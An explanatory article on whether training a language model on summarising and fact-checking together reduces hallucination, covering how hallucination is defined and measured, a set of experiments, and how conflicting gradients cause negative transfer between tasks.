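# Multi-task fine-tuning against hallucination in language models, and negative transfer between tasks

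## Hallucination and training on several tasks at once

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and the result can be fluent but wrong. Hallucination commonly means output that is stated as fact but is false or not supported by the source text. Developers have tried many remedies, such as letting the model look up information before it answers. Another proposal is to train a model on several tasks together, such as summarising documents and checking claims, so that what it learns from one task improves its performance on the other. Joint training can also make a model worse at a task it would have learned well alone, which researchers call negative transfer.

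### Faithfulness and factuality

Generated text can fail on faithfulness, which is agreement with the text the model received, or on factuality, which is agreement with real-world facts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an unfaithful summary. According to a news article, a COVID-19 vaccine will probably not be ready that year, although clinical trials have begun. The model's summary is that China has already started clinical trials. Nothing in the article concerns China, so the summary would be unfaithful even if China had started trials.

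Now suppose someone asks a model, with no document attached, what year the actor Brad Pitt was born, and the model answers 1961. The right year is 1963. The model had no source to depart from and relied on what it had learned in training, so this is an error of factuality.

Ji and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which can't be confirmed or refuted from the source. A summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, when the article gives 2019, contains an intrinsic hallucination. The sentence about China is extrinsic. Extrinsic additions are sometimes true, and a reader may find them useful.

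Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the distinction into two rules for labelling an answer. Write $a$ for the answer, $R$ for the reference text and $c$ for a single claim within the answer. A label of 1 marks a hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ lacks support in } R$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ contradicts } R, \text{ or is specific, checkable and false}$$

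The rules give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They differ when a correct answer includes a true detail that is not in $R$, which the faithfulness rule counts as a hallucination and the factuality rule does not. A model that learns during training to leave out whatever is not in $R$ will therefore improve under the faithfulness rule without learning any new facts.

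### Fine-tuning on one task or several

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of general text (pretraining). Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. The loss is a number that is high when the model assigns the desired output a low probability. The gradient of the loss gives the direction of change in each weight that would reduce it, and each training step moves the weights slightly in that direction.

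Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so developers often keep the original model fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, the thin matrices might be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together these hold about 131,000 numbers, and only they change during training. Other designs are similarly small. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, mention an adapter with 28 million trained weights for models with about 7 billion, or 0.4 percent.

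In multi-task fine-tuning, or joint training, the examples come from several tasks and all of them act on the same weights. The training minimises a joint loss

$$L = \sum_i w_i L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss on task $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that task. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so every step is a weighted compromise between the changes that the separate tasks call for. The task whose performance matters is the main task, and a task that the developer adds in order to help it is an auxiliary task.

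A developer can set the $w_i$ directly, but more often the mixture of examples determines them. If 90 percent of the examples are summaries and 10 percent are fact-checks, the average loss per example is $0.9\,L_{\text{sum}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{check}}$, so the shares act as the weights. If the software averages over tokens instead of examples, the weights also depend on the length of the outputs. With equal numbers of 100-token summaries and one-token verdicts, the verdicts supply only about 1 percent of the terms in the loss, so it would be misleading to describe the training as half fact-checking.

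The argument that extra tasks can help a model learn its main task is older than current language models. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained small neural networks on simulated images of a road. The main task was to predict the steering direction. The eight auxiliary tasks included predicting the number of lanes, the position of the road's edges and the brightness of its surface, and all nine tasks shared one layer of internal units. The steering error was 16 percent lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone, and 28 percent lower than the average of such networks. Both conditions used the same images and differed only in the extra labels.

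Caruana then tested whether the gain came from the content of the auxiliary labels or from a side effect of having more outputs. Randomly shuffling these labels among the images kept their overall distribution but broke their connection with the main task. Performance fell back to about the single-task level. Caruana's explanation is that tasks can need the same internal feature. A model learns a feature better from two sets of noisy labels that depend on it than from one, and a feature that is hard to learn from the main task may be easy to learn from an auxiliary one. For hallucination, the hope would be that whether a document supports a sentence is such a feature, which a model learns weakly from example summaries and directly from fact-checking labels.

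The analogy is imperfect because Caruana's auxiliary tasks added labels to the same inputs, while an auxiliary task for a language model usually comes with its own examples and often its own documents. A gain may therefore come simply from more training text.

Caruana also saw joint training do harm. Networks ranked 14,199 pneumonia patients by risk, and the error was the death rate among those ranked safest. Adding an output that learned the same risk with a different error measure cut this error by 11 percent when the network had to pick the safest tenth of patients. When it had to pick the safest half, the error rose by 2 percent, which was not statistically significant. Caruana advised treating multitask learning as "a tool that must be tested on each problem".

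### What counts as negative transfer

Such a test is a comparison between two training runs:

$$\text{transfer} = (\text{target score after joint training}) - (\text{target score after training without the auxiliary task})$$

A source task is one that the model trains on, and the target task is the one on which the effect is measured. Suppose 80 percent of a model's summaries are faithful after training on summaries alone, and 77 percent after fact-checking is added to the training mixture. The transfer is then minus 3 percentage points, which makes it negative transfer. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) credits Rosenstein and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration of negative transfer, which they attributed to tasks that were too dissimilar.

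The formal definition comes from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*. With $A$ for the training algorithm, $S$ and $T$ for the source and target data, and $R$ now for the expected error on the target, negative transfer occurs when

$$R(A(S,T)) > R(A(\emptyset,T))$$

(They count errors where the formula above counts successes, so the sign is reversed.) The same $A$ appears on both sides. Comparing a jointly trained model with the best specialised system available would mix up the difference in method with the effect of the source data. The original model before any fine-tuning is an equally poor baseline, because a jointly trained model can beat it by a wide margin and still be worse than a model trained on the main task alone.

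Wang and colleagues add that whether a source task helps depends on how much target data there is. With few target examples, the baseline is weak and almost any related data will improve on it, but with many, even a slightly different source task may hurt. A gain measured with 500 example summaries is therefore weak evidence of a gain with 50,000.

The size of the training set can also confound the comparison. Suppose the baseline is trained on 6,000 summaries. Adding 6,000 fact-checks doubles the data and probably the number of training steps, and either could account for an improvement. Keeping the total at 6,000, with 3,000 examples of each task, halves the number of summaries, which could account for a loss. A further run on 12,000 summaries would show whether fact-checks help more than the same number of additional summaries, which is often what a developer wants to know.

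Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, deal with the problem by fixing the budget at 6,000 examples per run. These are divided equally among the source tasks, so each added task displaces examples of the others. They also keep the target task out of the training, so no run loses target examples to make room for a source, and differences in the target score reflect the choice of source tasks. However, this design does not directly address the case of a developer who has target examples and plans to use them.

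### How researchers measure hallucination

Both sides of the subtraction need a score, and for a long time that score was word overlap, measured by ROUGE against a reference text. ROUGE is a poor guide to truth because changing one digit of a date barely changes the overlap. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE and a language model judge with human verdicts on 200 answers. ROUGE had an agreement score of 0.14, and the language model had 0.72. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller, but it would have to be much smaller for ROUGE to be an acceptable measure.

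Three kinds of measure have largely taken its place in work on hallucination. One is the entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. When the premise is the source document and the hypothesis is the summary, the estimated probability of implication serves as a faithfulness score. Ji and colleagues report that classifiers trained only on the usual entailment data, where premises are much shorter than real documents, transfer poorly to summaries. These classifiers also measure only faithfulness, so they do not distinguish true statements from false ones when neither is supported by the source.

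A model judge is a second language model prompted to decide whether an answer contains a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges on 900 answers that a human annotator had labelled for factual correctness. On a subset of 300, a second annotator agreed closely with the first (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.81). No automatic method came near that level of agreement. Much of the disagreement came from the judges' instructions. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement with the human improved when the prompt asked whether the answer was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it. The same answers can therefore yield different hallucination rates depending on the prompt. If joint training merely teaches a model to leave out true extra details, a judge that checks for support in the reference will record fewer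 hallucinations, which readers could mistake for a gain in factuality.

Claim-by-claim checking splits an output into short single-fact statements and judges each one. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of all claims}}$$

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) applies the procedure to medical questions. A judge model labels every claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, using the case, the answer options and a human-written explanation. Claims that this material can't settle are checked a second time, against 346,691 passages from medical reference works. The second check matters because, as Valjakka and colleagues point out, splitting an answer into claims does not determine what each claim has to agree with.

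All of these methods use human labels as the standard, and those labels also contain errors. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examines cases from two sets of labelled summaries where two model judges agreed with each other but not with the original label. New human adjudicators agreed with the models in 71 percent of these cases in one set and 87 percent in the other. Label errors alone are reason to treat a difference of a point or two between training runs with some suspicion.

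Even with a good judge, a hallucination rate can fall after joint training for reasons other than better grounding. Two possible reasons are the extra data discussed above and shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with three claims has a 14 percent chance. A model trained to give one-word verdicts may well write shorter answers, which would improve a per-answer score even if each claim were no more accurate. *The Illusion of Progress* found that simple statistics of answer length rival elaborate hallucination detectors.

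Refusals have a similar effect. *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorts answers into correct ("aligned"), hallucinated and abstained. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8 percent of questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0 percent and Gemma on 58.7 percent. The difference arose because Llama declined to answer about 31 percent of questions and Gemma fewer than 3 percent. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, which would give both models a hallucination rate of 61.2 percent. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) argues for reporting the error rate together with coverage, the share of questions that the model answers.

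### The proposal in the hallucination literature

Ji and colleagues applied the multitask argument to text generation. They suggest that a model trained on a single dataset may hallucinate because it learns patterns specific to that dataset and fails to learn what the task requires. They suggest that adding well-chosen tasks can correct this. Their examples pair translation with word alignment (matching each word of the translation to its source), summarisation with entailment, and question answering with extracting the passage that justifies the answer. They add that the choice of tasks is crucial and that joint training has its own difficulties.

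Alansari and Luqman repeat the reasoning for large language models, using summarisation and fact-checking as their example. They say that training on fact-checking teaches the model to assess factual statements, which helps keep false ones out of its summaries. They also warn of negative transfer when tasks teach conflicting features. They cite Ji and colleagues and a general 2020 survey of multi-task learning, but no experiment that compares a model trained on both tasks together with one trained on summarisation alone. Their example is a reasonable guess based on older and smaller systems.

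Researchers who expect joint training to work argue that writing a faithful text and checking one both require knowing what a source supports, so practice at either should improve both. Others argue that tasks compete for the weights they share, because a change that lowers the loss on one task can raise it on another (gradient conflict). Siboni and Rostami found pairs of tasks in which training on A helps B but training on B hurts A. They therefore take neither side in general and argue that researchers have to measure the effect of each source task on each target.

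## The case for training a model to write and to check together

Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) write in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* that "a faithful summary is entailed by its source". Fact-checking likewise tests whether a claim follows from a document. Both tasks therefore depend on working out who did what, how many there were, and whether the text affirms or denies it. If a model uses the same weights to do this for both tasks, training it to check claims should also improve how it reads the sources it summarizes.

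Training a model to check also gives it labelled examples of errors, which ordinary training on summaries lacks. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) points out that most summarisation systems learn to give the words of a reference summary a high probability, which does not necessarily reward faithfulness. Their training data provides an acceptable summary of each document but no fluent, plausible summaries labelled as wrong, and a fact-checking dataset has many such cases.

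Using one joint model can also cost less than using several separate ones. Larsson, Grunnaleite and Setty (2026) make this argument in *One LLM to Train Them All* for fact-checking systems, where developers often fine-tune a separate model for each step. The saving is worthwhile even if no task improves, provided none gets much worse. Adapters weaken the argument somewhat, since several small adapters can share one copy of the base model.

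### One news item, two kinds of training example

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Ensure the Correctness of the Summary*, discuss a sentence from a news report. Brazilian stocks rose, led by consumer stocks, after the government said it would not restrict consumer credit. A human-written headline and a faulty one from a summarisation model are enough to build examples for both tasks:

| Task | Input | Desired output |
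|---|---|---|
| Summarising | The news sentence | "Brazil stocks rise after government rules out credit restraints" |
| Checking | The news sentence and the claim "Brazil stocks rise after government rules out credit restraints" | Supported |
| Checking | The news sentence and the claim "Brazil stocks rise on consumer credit concerns" | Unsupported |

Write $x$ for the news sentence, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the headline, $c$ for a claim and $v$ for the verdict. The losses on the two tasks are

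$$L_{\text{write}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \qquad L_{\text{check}} = -\log p(v \mid x, c)$$

Both probabilities depend on $x$, and in a jointly trained model the same weights process $x$ in both cases. Suppose the model has produced "Brazil stocks rise after government" and must predict the next words. To give "rules out" a higher probability than "imposes", it must internally represent the sentence in which the government said no. It needs the same information to tell a supported claim from an unsupported one. If the model gets the verdict wrong, the training step changes the weights that represent the negation, which may improve the next headline it writes.

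Writing also differs from checking in that a writer has to choose what to include and commit to one word at a time, while a checker is given the whole claim before it reaches a verdict. Alansari and Luqman note that models hallucinate less often when they select from fixed options than when they write freely. A model could therefore become good at checking claims and still make mistakes in the parts of writing that checking doesn't train.

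Checking examples help only if the model has to read the source to answer them. Keinan and Tsarfaty built theirs from existing Hebrew datasets, two of which contain articles with human-written summaries. They used an article and its summary as an entailed pair. To make a contradiction, they edited the summary by rule, such as by swapping a place name or changing a number, and kept the result if a language model judged it grammatical and contradictory. For pairs with neither relation, they matched an article with the summary of another, similar article. They didn't create contradictions by simply negating the verb, because a classifier could recognise those sentences without seeing the source.

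Even after these precautions, a classifier that saw only the claims got 42 percent of the labels right, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They cite 72 percent for SNLI, a large English collection of sentence pairs used in the early experiments below. So a model can learn much of SNLI from the style of the claims alone, and that habit would not improve its summaries.

Checking may not be a single skill either. Keinan and Tsarfaty fine-tuned language models on pairs from one kind of source at a time and tested them on two other inference datasets. Pairs made from question-answering data raised the average score (from 0 to 1) by 0.041 in one case and 0.012 in the other. Pairs made from summaries lowered it by 0.080 and 0.021. The test sets were translations from English, which may explain some of the loss. Still, if practice at checking summaries does not reliably improve other kinds of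 checking, there is less reason to assume that it improves writing.

Human-written summaries can also contain details that their sources don't support. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, authorities refuse neo-Nazi groups permission to demonstrate in the Austrian capital. The headline attributes the refusal to "Vienna police" and puts the demonstration "downtown", but the source sentence mentions neither. Joint training would reward the model for writing this headline and, if the labels are strict, for calling it unsupported. The case for joint training therefore assumes that someone has filtered the summaries first.

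### Early experiments with summaries

In *Soft Layer-Specific Multi-Task Summarization with Entailment and Question Generation*, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) used a network with about 23 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. A two-layer encoder read the article and a two-layer decoder wrote the summary. An attention mechanism determined which parts of the article the decoder drew on for each word it wrote.

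The researchers added two auxiliary tasks. In entailment generation, the network receives a sentence and writes another that follows from it. In question generation, it receives a sentence and writes a question that the sentence answers, which should teach it to find important details. Neither task requires the network to judge whether a claim is correct, so the experiment tests something closely related to fact-checking but not fact-checking itself.

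Guo and colleagues reasoned that layers close to the words handle word structure, which differs between tasks, and that layers further in handle meaning. The tasks therefore shared only the encoder's second layer, the attention mechanism and the decoder's first layer. They also shared these softly. Each task kept its own copy of the weights, and the loss included a penalty on the distance between the copies:

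$$L = L_{\text{sum}} + \gamma \lVert \theta_s - \psi_s \rVert$$

Here $\theta_s$ is the summariser's copy, $\psi_s$ is the auxiliary task's copy, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the penalty pulls them together.

On CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles with summaries of several sentences, ROUGE-1, which counts single words in common with the reference, rose from 39.56 to 39.84 with entailment generation and to 39.81 with both auxiliary tasks. The gains were larger on Gigaword, where the task is to turn one sentence into a headline. ROUGE-1 there rose from 34.26 to 35.45 with entailment generation and to 35.98 with both tasks. Human judges also compared 100 pairs of CNN/DailyMail summaries for relevance, which covered both correctness and choice of content. They preferred the jointly trained model's summary 43 times and the baseline's 22 times.

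The comparison of sharing methods matters more for current practice. When the tasks used the same weights in the shared layers (hard sharing), ROUGE-1 was 39.51, marginally below the single-task baseline. When they softly shared the attention mechanism and the layers nearest the words, it was 39.32. Ordinary joint fine-tuning uses hard sharing in every layer it trains, so the gain that Guo and colleagues found depended on a design that most developers no longer use. Hard sharing may work better in a large pretrained model than it did in a small network, but that needs its own evidence.

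To test whether the extra text alone could explain the improvement, they trained word representations on the auxiliary datasets and gave these to a summariser, which did significantly worse than the jointly trained models. This rules out a benefit from exposure to more words, but not from more training in writing sentences of any kind.

Li and colleagues tested a pairing closer to writing and checking. They argued that entailment is more naturally a classification task, so they trained a network to label sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neither, and shared its encoder with a headline generator. They trained on 10 batches of sentence pairs after every 100 batches of headlines. ROUGE-1 rose from 43.76 to 45.11 on one Gigaword test set. An earlier design that shared the decoder with entailment generation reached 44.69. Recognising entailment helped a little more than generating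 it, although the two designs also differed in which part they shared.

Learning to write could also help a model check. As Li and colleagues increased the share of sentence pairs in training, the entailment classifier became more accurate and eventually outperformed a classifier trained alone.

### What overlap with a reference misses

The gains in these results are measured in ROUGE, which is a poor guide to truth. Li and colleagues give an example in their own paper. France won a women's team fencing title by beating China, and the reference headline was "france beats china for women 's epee team gold". A summarisation model produced "canada wins women 's epee team event", which names the wrong winner. The two headlines share four words, counting "'s", so the model's headline gets a ROUGE-1 score of 50, well above the basic model's average of 43.76.

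Overlap scores and hallucination can rise together. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation* (2023) found that methods for transferring a summariser from English to other languages improved its performance in those languages, but the transferred models hallucinated more than comparable English models. A better summarisation score after joint training is therefore weak evidence that the model hallucinates less.

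The objection doesn't invalidate the 2018 experiments, because both used other measures besides ROUGE. Guo and colleagues ran an entailment classifier over the summaries and found that adding entailment generation raised the average probability that the article entailed a summary sentence from 0.907 to 0.912. The difference was statistically significant but very small, and entailment classifiers of that period were unreliable on long documents. A simpler count gives more persuasive evidence, since names that appeared in the summary but not in the article became 17.2 percent less frequent. Such names are a real kind of hallucination, though the count misses summaries that use the right names but get wrong who did what.

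Li and colleagues had five postgraduates judge 500 summaries for wrong information. The basic model was correct 60.6 percent of the time and their full model 74.2 percent, which looks like strong support. However, the full model had three additions:

- a mechanism that filters secondary information out of the source (selective encoding), which alone brought the figure to 69.4 percent
- the encoder shared with entailment recognition
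- a reward in training for headlines that a separate classifier judged to follow from the source

The second and third together account for the remaining 4.8 points, and the human evaluation does not separate them. Treating the figures as two independent samples of 500 gives a margin of error of about 5.6 points on that difference. Judging the same sentences under both conditions may make the comparison somewhat more precise, but joint training itself has no measured effect on correctness here.

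Their automatic score has a similar problem. The average entailment score rose from 0.46 for the basic model to 0.63 with the shared encoder and the reward. The score appears to come from the same classifier that supplied the reward, so some of the rise comes from training the model to score well on that classifier. Human-written headlines scored only 0.72, which fits the Vienna example.

### Verdicts and summaries from the same evidence

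Cekinel and Karagoz (2024), in *Explaining Veracity Predictions with Evidence Summarization*, trained a model on fact-checking and summarising at once. The encoder reads a claim with its evidence and passes its output to a decoder, which writes a summary that serves as a justification, and to two small layers that predict whether the claim is true. Each input has labels for both tasks, as the road images did in Caruana's experiment, and the joint model gets no additional documents. They kept the same architecture for the summarising baseline and set the weight of the verdict task to zero, so the comparison is a fair test of transfer.

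They used two versions of one pretrained model. T5 had general training only, while Flan-T5 had also learned to follow instructions on many tasks. On a set of health claims, joint training had opposite effects on them:

| Model | ROUGE-1, summaries only | ROUGE-1, joint | Verdict accuracy, verdicts only | Verdict accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 30.90 | 32.55 | 71.05% | 70.32% |
| Flan-T5 | 33.50 | 32.38 | 73.56% | 76.64% |

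In each case one task gained and the other lost. Summaries on a second dataset, built from Wikipedia, showed much the same pattern, with T5 rising from 65.94 to 68.16 and Flan-T5 falling from 68.79 to 66.75. When the weights of the two losses were adjusted automatically during training, Flan-T5 recovered to 68.84 and kept a slight gain in verdict accuracy, so part of its decline probably came from how the losses were weighted. Flan-T5, which already had broad training on instructions, is the better guide to current models, and its summaries gained essentially nothing.

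The objection about overlap applies fully here, because Cekinel and Karagoz scored the summaries with ROUGE alone. On the Wikipedia data, GPT-3 wrote the reference summaries, so the score measures resemblance to another model's writing. One of their examples shows the risk. The evidence gives the shares of men and women who had drunk nothing, a little or a lot on the previous day. The joint model wrote that Americans drink too much alcohol "even if they don't drink at all on any given day". This summary agrees with the verdict that the claim is true, but it is not an acceptable account of the evidence.

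### Recalling a fact before answering

Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, brought multi-task training to a larger language model, Llama-2-7B. Their method, F2, concerns questions that the model answers from memory, so its target is factuality. Each training example has a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a relevant fact $k$ from Wikipedia, from which they form three tasks:

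$$L_{QA} = -\log p(a \mid q) \qquad L_R = -\log p(k \mid q) \qquad L_{FQA} = -\log p(a \mid q, k)$$

The model learns to answer directly, to recall the fact, and to answer when given the fact. By the rule for joint probabilities, $p(k \mid q)\,p(a \mid q, k) = p(k, a \mid q)$, so the sum $L_R + L_{FQA}$ trains the model to produce the fact and the answer together. Hu and colleagues also gave slightly more weight to names and other key words within the facts, and trained only the ten parts of the network they had found most closely associated with hallucination. F2 does not train the model to judge claims, so it supports the general idea of dividing a task and training on the parts but provides little evidence about checking.

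The benchmarks measure false content more directly than ROUGE does, because they test whether the model gives true statements a higher probability than false ones. On FACTOR, where the model chooses between true and false continuations of a text, accuracy rose from 72.2 to 74.9 percent on news and from 58.7 to 61.1 percent on Wikipedia. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model ranked the best answer first on 24.5 percent of questions, almost unchanged from 24.6 percent.

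These comparisons are with the model before fine-tuning, so they don't show what the extra tasks added. An ablation gives better evidence of that. Hu and colleagues combined each fine-tuned version with TruthX, a technique that edits the model's internal representations, and tested it on TruthfulQA. The version trained on plain question answering scored 51.29 percent and the version trained on all three tasks scored 51.77, a difference of four questions. But for each version they reported the checkpoint that did best on TruthfulQA itself, which can easily produce a gap of that size. A second measure, the share of probability that the model gave to true answers, was about one point higher with all three tasks.

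### One small model for several fact-checking tasks

In the most informative recent comparison, Larsson and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on three fact-checking tasks: deciding whether a statement is worth checking, whether a passage contains relevant evidence, and how far the evidence supports or refutes a claim. They trained adapters on each task separately and on all three together. In one version, a small classification layer for each task produced the label. In another, the model wrote the label in reply to an instruction.

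They report relative improvements of up to 44, 54 and 31 percent on the three tasks. Those gains are over prompting, which means giving the model instructions, with or without a few examples, and no training. Against separately trained models the picture is different. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every label equally:

| Task | Prompting with examples | Classification layer, separate | Classification layer, joint | Written label, separate | Written label, joint |
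|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim detection | 76.1 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 89.6 |
| Evidence ranking | 66.5 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
| Stance detection | 51.1 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 68.5 |

(For evidence ranking with separate training and written labels, Larsson and colleagues print 46.1. The scores for the two labels average 69.1, so the printed figure is probably an error, and with it goes what would have been the largest gain from joint training.)

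The joint model beat prompting by a wide margin on every task. In the strongest version, which used classification layers, separately trained models beat the joint model on all three. When the model wrote its labels instead, joint training helped on two of the three tasks, but the joint model did not match the best separate model on any of them. The differences in stance detection were not statistically significant, and the claim detection test set has only 318 statements, so a one-point difference there is about three statements. For the first two tasks, the scores in the table give improvements over prompting of about 20 percent each, smaller than the headline figures.

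Adjusting the task weights could push the joint model past the separate one on a single task. With claim detection weighted four times as heavily as evidence ranking and twice as heavily as stance detection, claim detection reached 94.0, but evidence ranking fell to 73.7. Some task orders raised evidence ranking above its separate score, but stance detection then dropped to about 65. No reported setting beat the separate models on every task.

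This is decent support for the cost argument, since a developer who wants one model for the whole process gives up one to three points in exchange for simpler deployment. It is much weaker evidence that practice at one task improves another. All three tasks also end in a label, so the experiment cannot show how training a model to check affects its writing.

### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to train a current language model on summarising and fact-checking, train the same model on summarising alone, and compare how often the two hallucinate. Cekinel and Karagoz studied this pair of tasks but did not measure how often the model hallucinated. Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues come close in *Don't Believe Everything You Read* (2023). They tagged each hallucinated word in dialogue summaries by type and used the tags to make language models' summaries more faithful, but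 tagging words within a summary is a narrower task than checking claims against evidence. The eight task types that Siboni and Rostami studied include neither summarising nor fact-checking. Several groups have trained models to both produce and verify answers in mathematical and similar reasoning, as in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), but those problems have checkable answers, unlike most summarising tasks.

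Recent work on faithful summaries mostly keeps the checker separate from the writer. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B to read a document and one turn of a generated conversation and answer "faithful" or "unfaithful". The examples have the same form as the checking examples above, but the resulting model only flags errors in another model's text. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), a detector marks unsupported statements in a medical summary, such as a negative ultrasound result that is not in the record, and the summariser revises them. The detector's findings also guide further training of the summariser. Checking thus improves writing in these systems without shared weights. A separate checker may also catch errors that the writer would miss.

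In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) offer some of the best evidence that writing and checking draw on the same information. They trained small models to prefer a correct summary to a copy with errors inserted. A simple classifier fitted to the models' internal values during writing detected hallucinations reasonably well, and it worked better on models that had been through this training. The result also suggests that if a model already represents the difference between supported and unsupported text while it writes, more practice at checking may not supply what it lacks.

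The same experiments suggest that joint training would have the most room to help small models. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 models scored 0.72 on faithfulness with 0.5 billion weights and 0.95 with 7 billion. Preference training raised these scores to 0.77 and 0.96. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes hallucination as persisting in models of the GPT-4o generation. But a gain measured on a model with 23 million weights, or even 500 million, may shrink to almost nothing on a model that is already right most of the time.

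The direct comparison would take little compute. Larsson and colleagues' fastest joint training run took about two hours on a single graphics processor. Evaluation would be harder, as it would require checking the summaries claim by claim and recording their length.

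## The case that tasks trained together get in each other's way

Sceptics and supporters of joint training both start from the fact that the tasks share weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, write that training several tasks at once "inevitably results in conflicting gradients" over those weights and so makes the model worse at each task. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the objectives of different tasks as competing "rather than composing additively". On this view, a summariser that also learns to check claims will probably lose some of its skill at writing.

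Researchers have proposed four ways that training tasks together can hurt performance: the tasks' gradients oppose each other, one task's data far outweighs another's, there are too few trained weights to learn both tasks, or habits of format or length carry over from one task to the next. All four can occur in the same training run, so a poor final score doesn't show which of them caused it.

### Opposing gradients

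Take a model with only two trainable weights and two tasks. At the current weights, the gradients of the two losses are

$$g_1 = (3, 1) \qquad g_2 = (-2, 1)$$

A training step subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number $r$, from the weights. A step on either task lowers the second weight, but a step on task 1 lowers the first weight while a step on task 2 raises it. The dot product of the two gradients is $3 \times (-2) + 1 \times 1 = -5$, which is negative, so the gradients conflict.

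In joint training with equal weights, the step follows the sum of the gradients, $(1, 2)$. The losses change by approximately

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -r\, g_1 \cdot (g_1 + g_2) = -r(10 - 5) = -5r$$

$$\Delta L_2 \approx -r\, g_2 \cdot (g_1 + g_2) = -r(5 - 5) = 0$$

A step on task 2 alone would have cut its loss by $5r$, so the conflict has cancelled all of task 2's progress. Task 1's loss falls by half of the $10r$ that a step on task 1 alone would have achieved.

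Doubling the weight of task 1 changes the step direction to $2g_1 + g_2 = (4, 3)$. Loss 1 then falls by about $15r$ and loss 2 rises by about $5r$. The joint loss, which counts task 1 twice, still falls by about $25r$, so a developer who watches only the joint loss will not see that task 2 got worse.

Two tasks can conflict without raising either loss. Loss 2 rises only when the opposing pull from task 1 is greater than the squared length of task 2's own gradient. A weaker conflict just slows learning on task 2.

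### Why conflict at one step does not settle the outcome

These figures hold for one small step, and the gradients change as training goes on. Suppose the two weights are $x$ and $y$ and the losses are

$$L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(3x + y)^2 \qquad L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(-2x + y)^2$$

At $x = 0$, $y = 1$, the gradients are the same as in the example. With $r = 0.1$ and equal weights, the first step reduces loss 1 from 0.5 to 0.125 and leaves loss 2 at 0.5. Task 1's gradient is now half as long, so it no longer cancels the progress on task 2, and the second step reduces loss 2 to 0.28. Further steps bring both losses to zero, since $x = 0$, $y = 0$ solves both tasks. Neither task ends up worse than it would have been alone, even though the gradients conflicted at the start.

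If $y$ is instead frozen at 1 and only $x$ can change, no value of $x$ solves both tasks. Task 1 alone would reach zero loss at $x = -1/3$, and task 2 alone at $x = 1/2$. Joint training settles at $x = -1/13$, where loss 1 is 0.30 and loss 2 is 0.67. Loss 2 started at 0.5, so joint training leaves task 2 worse off than no training. In this example, whether the early conflict turns into negative transfer depends on how many weights training can change.

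Conflict is common in real models. Cai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems and general chat. In this method, the model writes several answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In Llama, the maths and chat gradients often opposed each other. Qwen trained on an equal mixture scored about 3 points lower on maths than a maths-only model and about 10 points lower on chat than a chat-only model. When the researchers removed the opposing part of the gradients within each component of the network, Qwen's average over all benchmarks rose from 40.4 to 44.9, which suggests that conflict caused at least some of the lower scores.

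Other measurements fit the theory less well. Wang, Li and colleagues examined gradients from 15 tasks in two small models and found that most of the weights active in several tasks received gradients of the same sign across those tasks. This is awkward for a paper that attributes interference to conflicting gradients, but it doesn't refute the idea, because counting signs ignores the size of the gradients. In the worked example, the gradients have the same sign on one of the two weights, but their dot product is still $-5$ because the signs differ on the weight where the gradients are larger.

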